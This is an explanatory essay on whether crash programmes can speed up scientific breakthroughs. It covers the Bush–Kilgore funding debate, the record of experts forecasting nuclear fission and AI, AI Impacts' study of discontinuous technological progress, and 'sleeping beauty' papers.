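# The timing of scientific breakthroughs, and whether large programmes can speed them up

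## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

A scientific breakthrough is a discovery or invention that makes possible a large body of new work or a new capability. The structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick worked out in 1953, is a standard example, since much of modern genetics builds on it. Historians, economists and governments have long wanted to know what determines when breakthroughs happen, and whether anyone can make them happen sooner. Since the Second World War, this has also been a question about public money. Governments can pay scientists to follow their curiosity or fund a large effort to reach a named goal, and most do some of both.

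People do basic research to understand something, without having to produce anything practical. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, from the 1860s, came out of basic research. Targeted research is work that a funder pays for to solve a stated practical problem, such as finding better malaria drugs. A crash programme is a concentrated, well-funded effort to reach one stated goal by an early date. For example, President Kennedy set Apollo the goal in 1961 of landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out, and NASA did it in July 1969. Politicians and journalists more often call such an effort a "moonshot", or a "Manhattan-style project" after the American project that built the first atomic bombs.

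The line between basic and targeted research is often blurry. In *The Crisis of Contemporary Science*, the historian Daniel Kevles describes a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the three American armed services funded after the Second World War. Its physicists did basic work on microwaves, and the services hoped engineers would soon use the results. A useful test is what the funder requires. If the physicists could satisfy the services by understanding microwaves better, the work was basic, even though everyone involved had radar in mind.

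### Three dates

People who argue about speeding up science often fail to distinguish three dates: when somebody discovers a principle, when somebody has a working device, drug or method, and when it is used widely enough to change how people live, work or fight. Brooks, in *The relationship between science and technology*, similarly separates science, technology and innovation, calling them "highly interdependent but distinct".

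Penicillin shows why it matters to separate these dates. Alexander Fleming noticed in London in 1928 that a mould was killing bacteria. A group at Oxford did not purify enough penicillin to treat a first patient until 1941, and Allied soldiers began to receive it in large quantities only around 1944. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the American wartime research office, wrote in *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945) that federal coordination and money took the drug from the early laboratory stage to large-scale production in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have needed. The wartime programme therefore brought large-scale supply forward, probably by years, but it could not affect the date of the discovery, which had happened more than a decade earlier. Bush also distinguished between these stages, writing that new treatments usually start in basic studies and that government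 leadership helps most in the development that follows.

The dates are further apart for radio. Maxwell's theory implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space, Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in the late 1880s, Guglielmo Marconi was using them to send messages by the mid-1890s, and ordinary households began listening to broadcasts in the 1920s. A well-funded effort to send messages without wires probably could not have succeeded in 1850, when nobody had reason to think radio waves existed, but the same effort in 1890 might have saved several years.

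A programme can also reach the second date without leading to the third. Apollo developed a working way to land people on the Moon, but regular travel there did not follow, and the landings ended in 1972.

The dates do not always come in this order, because a device can come before an important part of its principle. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, the economist Richard Nelson (2006) gives the example of William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, which built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley then saw that the existing theory of semiconductors was wrong or incomplete, and worked on a better one.

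### Bush's case for basic research

Bush wrote *Science—the Endless Frontier* in answer to a letter from President Roosevelt, who asked in November 1944 how the lessons of wartime science could serve the country in peace. According to AEI's *To Reshape Federal Science Funding, Lawmakers Should Look to the Past*, Bush had suggested the request himself to gain the upper hand in a debate already under way in the Senate.

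Bush wrote that new products rest on new principles, and that new principles come from basic research, which he defined as research "performed without thought of practical ends". He called the resulting stock of knowledge "scientific capital". He argued that wartime medical advances had been possible only because scientists had built up a large stock of it before the war. The United States had also relied heavily on European discoveries, and he thought it could not expect a ravaged Europe to keep supplying them.

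Bush argued that nobody can accurately predict what a particular investigation will yield, and that many important discoveries came from experiments with quite different purposes. But he thought it statistically certain that, across a large number of investigations, some fraction would prove highly useful. If he was right, a funder should support good scientists across many fields rather than try to pick the useful projects in advance.

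Bush trusted companies to turn new knowledge into products, since they could make money that way, but he did not expect them to support basic research on their own, because it was "essentially noncommercial in nature". In 1940, industry and government together spent $309 million on research, nearly all of it applied. Universities and private research institutes, where most basic research took place, spent about $35 million.

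Bush therefore proposed a new federal agency with stable funding over several years. The agency would run no laboratories of its own and would let the universities choose their methods, staff and subjects. He thought research stopped being basic once its funder wanted quick results.

Later writers drew from the report the linear model of innovation, in which basic research leads to technology development and then to commercial products, and public money belongs mainly at the start. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, attribute the model to the report itself. Historians have argued about whether Bush held it. There is some reason for doubt, because the report praises coordinated attacks on particular medical problems and asks for federal support of research on military problems, agriculture and housing.

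The model is too simple as a description of how technology advances. Shockley's work on an amplifier ran partly in the other direction, from technology to research. Nelson points out that doctors use effective drugs without fully knowing why they work, and that engineers rely on many solutions that they have merely learned to trust. Much research also aims at both understanding and use. The political scientist Donald Stokes used the name "Pasteur's Quadrant" for fields in which scientists seek deep understanding while trying to solve practical problems, as Louis Pasteur did with disease. Cancer research and computer science are examples. When two surveys asked industrial research managers which academic fields had contributed most to their successes, they mostly named fields of this kind. This is evidence against the view that useful technology comes mainly from research with no use in mind,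 but not against public support for basic research, since much of the work in Pasteur's Quadrant is basic.

### Why firms underinvest

Bush asserted that industry would neglect basic research. Two economists, Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962, explained why. They argued that a piece of research can be worth more to society as a whole than to whoever pays for it.

Suppose a project costs C and brings total benefits of B, and the firm that pays for it can keep a share s of those benefits. Society gains whenever B is greater than C, but the firm gains only when s × B is greater than C. Projects that meet the first condition but not the second are worth doing, but no firm will do them. For example, if a project costs $10 million and brings $100 million in benefits, a firm that can keep 5% of the benefits gets back $5 million, half of what it spent.

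For basic research, the share s tends to be very small, partly because other people can copy knowledge cheaply. Basic findings are also mostly used in further research, often in distant fields, so the discoverer has little hope of tracing every use and charging for it. *Promoting Research and Development*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that Watson and Crick received a minute fraction of the economic benefits of their discovery.

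Selling the knowledge directly is also difficult, because buyers cannot judge what a finding is worth until they know what it is, and by then they have it for nothing. Even if the sale falls through, a rival can profit from learning in general terms what was discovered, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Patents let a firm keep more of the value of its findings, but they also let it charge for knowledge that others could use at almost no extra cost, so fewer people use it. Investors also have no good way to insure against a project that finds nothing.

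Spending patterns at the time fit the theory. The Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946) estimated that American industry spent about 5% of its research money on basic research, and universities about 70% of theirs. These shares do not show how much basic research would have been enough.

Nelson has since qualified the argument, which treats universities as a remedy for market failure. He now thinks this view explains little about how universities and scientific communities produce knowledge. He also thinks that he and Arrow treated uncertainty too neatly. In many real cases, researchers could not have assigned a probability to what happened because they had not imagined it.

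The argument also leaves open who should choose the research subjects, which matters for crash programmes. It gives the public a reason to pay for research that firms neglect, but someone who accepts the whole argument can still want Congress to set the goals.

### Kilgore's case for public direction

Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia did want elected government to have that role. He was a small-town lawyer and a supporter of Roosevelt's New Deal. Kevles recounts that he admitted to "utter, absolute ignorance" of science, but he had learned a good deal about its importance from wartime hearings. Kilgore introduced bills for a national science foundation in 1942, 1943 and 1945, so his campaign began well before Bush's report.

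Kilgore thought that if taxpayers financed research, elected government should help set its aims and the public should have free use of the results. He wanted federal research to serve purposes such as cheap rural electricity, pollution control and help for small businesses. He also wanted to spread the money around the country and to include the social sciences. According to Gross and Sampat, critics of the wartime research office complained that it had concentrated its contracts in a few elite universities and firms and had given away rights to inventions that the public had paid for.

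Bush's camp feared that political control would ruin the research. Bush argued that an agency with practical duties is under constant pressure to show tangible results, and that exploratory work loses out whenever it competes with those duties. He thought the money should go to the best scientists, wherever they were.

Much of the quarrel was about control, not only about basic against applied research. Kilgore's own subcommittee called support for the basic sciences "the primary need" in a report published by the Senate Committee on Military Affairs. The compromise bill attached to the report reserved at least a quarter of the funds for distribution among the states and put a presidential appointee in charge.

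Disagreement over control also delayed the law. In 1947 Congress passed a version close to Bush's wishes, in which a part-time board would run the agency and choose its director. President Truman vetoed it because, he wrote in his veto message, it showed "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes" (quoted in Mazuzan 1994, *The National Science Foundation*). The National Science Foundation was created in 1950. Its director was a presidential appointee, as Kilgore had wished, and it mainly funded basic research at universities, as Bush had wished. Its first real budget was $3.5 million, about a tenth of what Bush had proposed for the first year. Neither man got the system he had designed, because by then the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied around 90% of federal research money.

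### Two opposing intuitions

Behind the dispute lie two views about breakthroughs, and each has good evidence behind it.

On one view, nobody can produce a breakthrough on demand, because anyone who knew in advance what they were going to discover would already have discovered it. Important results have often come from unrelated fields, so concentrating money on the obvious route may leave too little for the route that would have worked. On this view, wartime programmes succeeded by using up discoveries that others had made in peacetime. James Conant, Bush's deputy, accepted something close to this when he wrote that research in a crisis must draw on "the basic knowledge at hand".

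Others argue that concentrated effort has already produced breakthroughs to order, which sceptics say is impossible. Wartime programmes delivered the atomic bomb, effective radar and mass-produced penicillin within a few years, and Apollo met its deadline. Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines, was explicitly modelled on the Manhattan Project, and Gross and Sampat judge it the most successful part of the country's response to the pandemic. On this view, knowledge can go unused for years when nobody has the money or authority to bring the right people together, as happened with penicillin for most of the 1930s.

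The two views conflict less than they seem to if the first is mainly about discovering principles and the second mainly about building things. Even then, it may be unclear which view applies to a goal nobody has yet reached, because the missing part could be a principle or only money and engineering.

Artificial intelligence has revived the dispute because people now propose crash programmes for such a goal. Some want a project modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Others want national programmes that use AI to speed up discoveries in medicine, energy and other fields. These national programmes would test whether a government can bring forward the first of the three dates as well as the later ones.

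## How well have experts foreseen when breakthroughs would come?

People planning a crash programme have to judge how close its goal is, and they usually ask experts in the field. The best-known case of experts misjudging this is nuclear energy. The leading physicists of the 1930s argued in public about whether anyone could ever release it. Almost all of them missed nuclear fission, the process that made its release possible, even while some were producing fission in their own laboratories.

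### Nuclear energy, 1932 to 1939

Physicists had known since about 1903 that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traced four decades of predictions about whether anyone would put that energy to use. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps. In 1924 the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to release atomic energy eventually, but only after they had travelled to the Moon.

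In 1932 two results from Ernest Rutherford's Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge raised hopes. James Chadwick identified the neutron, a particle that can enter an atom's nucleus because it has no electric charge and the nucleus does not repel it. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of particle energy), but only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. Even with protons of just 20,000 electron volts, the experimenters would have put in more than 100,000 times as much energy as they got out.

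At a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Rutherford warned that expectations of power from the atom were "the merest moonshine", according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal Nature. In his native New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) carried a cable saying that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. But in the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he limited this to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". With that qualification he was right. By January 1936 he was telling an audience that slow neutrons opened new possibilities, if somebody could find a cheap way to produce them in quantity.

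Other experts disagreed about the prospects for nuclear energy. Albert Einstein was dismissive in 1934, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, thought it was just a matter of better marksmanship. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau came closest, saying in 1934 that physicists would have what they needed if somebody found a reaction that neutrons could start and that released more neutrons.

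Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, had already thought of a chain reaction while walking in London, bothered by Rutherford's remark. If an atom absorbs one neutron and releases two, those two can act on two more atoms, which release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings the number of atoms reacting would be about 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the Admiralty to keep the idea secret.

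Some writers treat this patent as an early design for the atomic bomb, but it was not a design for a bomb, or even for a reactor that would have worked. Szilard's main example was a chain of two alternating reactions:

- carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron
- beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

A double neutron is two neutrons bound together, and nobody had observed one. Each reaction in this chain leads to only one more, so the chain would not grow. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might release two separate neutrons, which would make the chain grow, but that reaction uses energy. He worked out how to draw heat from a reactor without knowing what its fuel would be. In one draft he named uranium and thorium as elements whose nuclei might break up and release energy, but he removed that passage. He was right that neutrons could carry a chain reaction, but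 he lacked an element that would sustain one and had no evidence that any existed, so a physicist who read the patent in 1935 could reasonably have ignored it.

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was already splitting uranium. In 1934 they bombarded it with neutrons, detected new kinds of radioactivity, and thought they had probably made elements heavier than uranium. Fermi did not learn until 1939 that they had split it. His biographer David Schwartz, in Smithsonian magazine's *How Scientific Chance and a Little Luck Helped Usher in the Nuclear Age*, mainly blames the limits of the group's chemistry. But excellent chemists in Berlin and Paris worked on the same puzzle from 1935 to 1938, and they also looked for heavy elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the uranium nucleus might be breaking into large pieces, but nobody followed this up.

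In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that a substance they had taken for radium was really barium, which has little more than half the atomic mass of uranium. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a neutron can make a uranium nucleus stretch and break like a drop of liquid, releasing about 200 million electron volts. Frisch called this fission. By April 1939, experiments in Paris and New York had indicated that each fission also releases two or more neutrons on average, so uranium was the element Szilard had needed for a chain reaction.

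Szilard himself had just given up. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw his patent, because indium, his latest candidate, had failed. A month later, having heard about fission, he cabled them to disregard the letter.

When Frisch told Bohr about fission, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Badash and colleagues think the surprise is understandable. In forty years of experiments, physicists had seen nuclei lose only small particles, so even the optimists were hoping to make known reactions more efficient and did not expect a new kind.

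Once they knew about fission, some physicists changed their forecasts quickly. Robert Oppenheimer, at Berkeley, first "proved" that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about bombs. Others were slower. Early in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", which he put at "ten percent" when his colleagues asked what he meant. In April, Bohr thought that making a bomb would take a country's entire efforts. Most physicists who discussed a weapon that year assumed that the next generation would build it, if anyone did. Fermi had a reactor running in December 1942, and the wartime bomb project produced usable weapons in 1945.

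Until fission was discovered in December 1938, experts had no good basis for predicting any date. Afterwards they knew the principle, but most of them overestimated how long it would take to build something with it.

### Are the famous failures typical?

Wilbur Wright provides another popular example. By his own account, given to a French flying club in 1908, he told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, both cite Rutherford, Fermi and Wright to argue that nobody should rely on experts' confident claims that a technology is impossible or distant.

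Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* is a reply to them. Aird accepts their conclusion but thinks these cases are weaker evidence for it than they seem:

- Rutherford's remark helped prompt Szilard's idea, so it was less of a coincidence that the idea came so soon afterwards. Some historians have also wondered whether Rutherford was deliberately playing down a possible weapon.
- Fermi's ten percent may have been a good estimate. If a forecaster says "ten percent" on ten occasions, the event should happen about once.
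- The only evidence for Wright's forecast is his own account seven years later, after he had become famous for proving it wrong. He may have improved the story, or he may just have been venting frustration in 1901.

A larger problem is how the writers found their examples. Suppose there are 10,000 expert forecasts on record. If experts are wrong 1% of the time, a writer looking for failures has 100 to choose from, and if they are wrong 99% of the time, the writer has 9,900. Either way, the writer can easily find four good stories, so the stories are almost no evidence about how often experts are wrong. Aird also suggests that if several authors use the same few murky cases, clear ones may be hard to find.

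Some readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would set off the discovery, which makes the story a better example of unpredictability. Another argued that an expert who privately thinks "ten percent" but publicly says "remote possibility" misleads the public just as badly as a wrong forecast would. The second objection seems right to me in practice. Isidor Rabi, who was in the room, made much the same point to Fermi, saying that if a doctor told him he had a remote chance of dying, and it was ten percent, he would get excited about it.

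The nuclear case also rests on more than a few quotations, because several of the world's best laboratories studied the products of fission for four years without recognising that nuclei were splitting. This is good evidence that experts can miss a breakthrough that is very close, but it does not show how often they do.

### Forecasts that somebody has scored

A better way to find out is to check many old forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018) did this in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, using 81 forecasts about ground-warfare technology in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, as a fully tested system, a product on sale or something in at least experimental use. A forecast scored 1 if entirely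 true and 0 if entirely false, with partial credit in between.

The military technology forecasts scored 0.76 for accuracy on average. Those about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), written for NATO's defence college by the same two researchers, repeated their favourable verdict.

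These impressive numbers have little to do with breakthroughs. Many of the forecasts described improvements to existing kinds of equipment, such as precision-guided mortar rounds. The study also had no penalty for failing to forecast technologies that later appeared, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation. Under this scoring, a physicist who made ten correct forecasts in 1930 but left out fission would have had a perfect score.

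Other researchers have used stricter rules and found much lower accuracy. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. She counted a forecast as successful only if its date was wrong by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

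By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. The rate was 37% for technology forecasts and about 19% for economic ones. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those that came from asking experts. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study, so they are a poor basis for judging experts in general.

Much of the gap between 76% and 35% probably comes from differences in scoring. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a device would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as correct. Under the 30% rule it would be a failure, because the device came 15 years early and the rule allows only seven and a half. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), an earlier study, supports this explanation. It found that experts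 were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

The studies differ on whether forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Fye and colleagues found that they do, with a success rate of only 14% for forecasts of more than ten years. Mullins found almost no difference in accuracy between ten-year forecasts and those of more than twenty years.

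Accuracy also seems to depend on the subject. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) discusses a review of 100 technology predictions from 1967. About 80% of those on computers and communications came true, but fewer than half of the others did. The reviewer attributed this to computers already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* (Tetlock et al., 2023) reports a similar variation in world politics, based on expert forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

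Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubted afterwards that anyone could learn much from old forecasts. He gives several reasons in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). Many forecasts are too vague to check, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so we can't tell a confident mistake from a cautious one. There is also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, and a forecaster can score well just by predicting easy things.

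Some forecasters now try to avoid these problems. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions, with dates, about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He began scoring them in *Predictions Scorecard* (2019) and planned to do so every year until 2050.

### Forecasts about AI

AI researchers have predicted breakthroughs both too early and too late. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years later, in 1997.

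More recently, forecasters have underestimated how soon breakthroughs would come. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, predicted events related to global risks. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and the experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems.

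A single result cannot prove that an 8.6% estimate was bad, just as it cannot prove that Fermi's ten percent was. But both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI, so bad luck is a less convincing explanation. The superforecasters, whose skill lies in general judgment, did worse here than people who knew the subject.

AI researchers' forecasts have moved in the same direction. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked people who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061, and in 2022 by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

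The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for machines being able to do every task, but 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view. The surveys are better evidence of how opinion has changed than of when such machines will arrive.

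Well-informed people still disagree about how soon AI will match human experts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it has advanced so quickly in mathematics. In a debate on Patel's podcast later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. But he also gave about a 20% chance, twice the probability that Fermi called remote, that AI would improve itself rapidly and surpass every human expert before 2029.

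Experts can disagree just as much about a single, precisely defined problem. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026. In November, after a run of AI results in the field, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. Lance Fortnow, who has also studied the problem for decades, sees no good approach to it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), he stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

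Both men know the field well and believe that P ≠ NP. They disagree about how soon someone will find the idea needed to prove it. As with fission before 1938, there is no known trend that would settle the question.

### Do the errors run early or late?

Two studies that scored forecasts, one by Fye and colleagues and one by Mullins, found that forecasters were about as likely to predict an event too early as too late. Most of the famous stories, however, are about experts who thought a breakthrough was further off than it was.

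Both findings leave out two groups, however. The first is forecasts of events that have still not happened, since nobody can calculate how many years early they were. All of these were too optimistic, such as the forecast that flying cars would be commonplace by 2010, so including them would make forecasters look more hasty. The second is breakthroughs that nobody forecast, such as fission, which no forecaster in 1930 had given a date. Including those would make forecasters look more often surprised. Nobody knows how large either group is, so the even split may not hold for breakthroughs.

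## Do breakthroughs come as sudden jumps, and how soon do they matter?

In Mullins's study of old forecasts, those that extended a measured trend came true more often than those that relied on experts' opinions. But extending a trend works only while progress keeps roughly its earlier pace. If breakthroughs often push a technology far ahead of its trend, this method will miss some of the most important events. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, spent several years looking for such jumps in the history of technology to learn whether AI might make one.

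### Measuring a jump

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, the researchers measured jumps in years of earlier progress. They chose something measurable, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and collected its record values over time. Then they judged whether the earlier records fitted a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated the average rate of progress. For a straight line, the calculation is:

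jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the old record

Because of the last term, a technology that makes no progress for a century and then catches up with its trend does not count as having jumped.

The group calls a jump of at least ten years a substantial discontinuity, and one of at least a hundred years a large one. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and that the new record plainly broke from it.

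Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without any resistance below a certain temperature, are a good example of a sudden jump. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest such temperature on record rose by about 0.41 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) a year until 1986, when it reached 35 kelvin. In 1987 a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen reached 93 kelvin. That rise of 58 kelvin in one year would have taken about 141 years at the old rate.

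The breakthrough had come a year earlier, with the discovery of the 35-kelvin material. It was a ceramic, which surprised physicists, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. Its discoverers won a Nobel Prize, but by this measure their discovery was a jump of only 26 years. The much larger jump came when other researchers tried similar materials.

### The ten largest clear jumps

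AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 case studies and found 88 substantial discontinuities, though many were in trends too sparse or noisy to be sure about. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
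| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 2,100 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a human-made object | About 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
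| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium-based superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | About 140 |

Of these jumps, only nuclear weapons and the superconductor depended on a discovery in basic physics made in the previous ten years.

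Some sudden jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Sixteen years of improvement showed up in the transatlantic record all at once. Ballistic missiles caused a similar jump because they have to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Grace points out that someone watching the trends for rockets could have predicted that jump.

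Other jumps depended on someone being willing to pay for them, so they provide little evidence about when new knowledge arrives. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and it lost money for years. The German army used the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, although it fired small shells inaccurately and wore out its barrels. Grace suggests that a gun of this kind may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one.

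The choice of measure also matters. The first Atlantic cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, while a ship needed more than a week. But a ship would still have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. After 1986, for example, the superconductor record rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year, roughly fourteen times the old rate. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

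Some famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an effective but unpleasant drug already existed. After the printing press arrived, book production in Western Europe began to double every 43 years instead of every 104, but researchers could not identify a clear jump. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the program behind the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend covered only two years.

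### How common are jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. This figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt. It asked on social media, offered a bounty, and searched the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound.

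The results also depend on which curve the researchers fitted. British warships grew at an accelerating rate in the decades before the *Great Eastern*. If people at the time had expected that acceleration to continue, the ship would have been only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend, rather than 400.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had probably not chosen them for advancing abruptly. He judged that 19 had advanced in a sudden jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the jumps big, and guessed that a third of those, or 4 of the 50 technologies, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

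Sempere relied mostly on encyclopedia entries and his own judgment, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. AI Impacts had already studied eight of his technologies, which allows a small check on his estimate. It had found large, robust jumps in three of them. This fits his estimate fairly well, but eight cases are too few to settle the matter.

Gradual progress can still bring sudden change for people who were not following it. Steamships improved over several decades in Europe and America, but most Japanese first encountered them in 1853, when American warships arrived. Conversely, a discovery can go almost unused for decades after it is published.

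### Sleeping beauties

Researchers call a paper a sleeping beauty if it receives few citations for many years and then begins to receive many. Anthony van Raan, who studies science statistically, introduced the name in 2004. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues devised a score for this pattern in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015) and applied it to 22 million papers from more than a century.

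To calculate the score, they plot a paper's citations per year and draw a straight line from its first year to its peak year. For each year, they take the gap between the line and the actual number of citations, and divide it by that number (or by 1 if there were none). The score, B, is the sum of the results:

B = Σ (ℓ<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub>) ÷ max(1, c<sub>t</sub>), for every year t from publication to the peak

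Here c<sub>t</sub> is the number of citations in year t, and ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the height of the line in that year. Suppose a paper gets no citations for ten years and then 20 in year ten, its peak. The line rises by two a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and B is 90. If the same peak came after twenty years without citations, B would be 190. A paper whose citations rose by the same number each year until its peak would score zero.

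The 14th-highest score, 2,258, belongs to a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen. They argued that quantum mechanics could not completely describe reality, because of what it implied about measurements on two particles that had interacted and then moved apart. Ke and colleagues date the paper's awakening to 1994. By then physicists had observed the effects that quantum mechanics predicted for such particles and were working out how to use them in cryptography and computing. Physicists knew of the paper from the start, and Bohr published a reply within months, but for decades few had a way to build on it.

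Other papers also began to attract wide attention when somebody found a use for them. A 1958 paper on a method for making graphite oxide did so in 2007, a few years after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Better experimental techniques brought new attention to some physics papers (*Kissed by a prince*, Physics Today, 2015). For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other fields.

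Estimates of how common sleeping beauties are depend on the definition, and Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between them and ordinary papers. Van Raan's original criteria picked out about 0.01% of papers, according to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*. His later study, *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), found 989,205 physics papers that nobody had cited for five years. Only 52 of them averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. With looser criteria, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) put the chance of becoming one at about one in a thousand for papers with few or no early citations.

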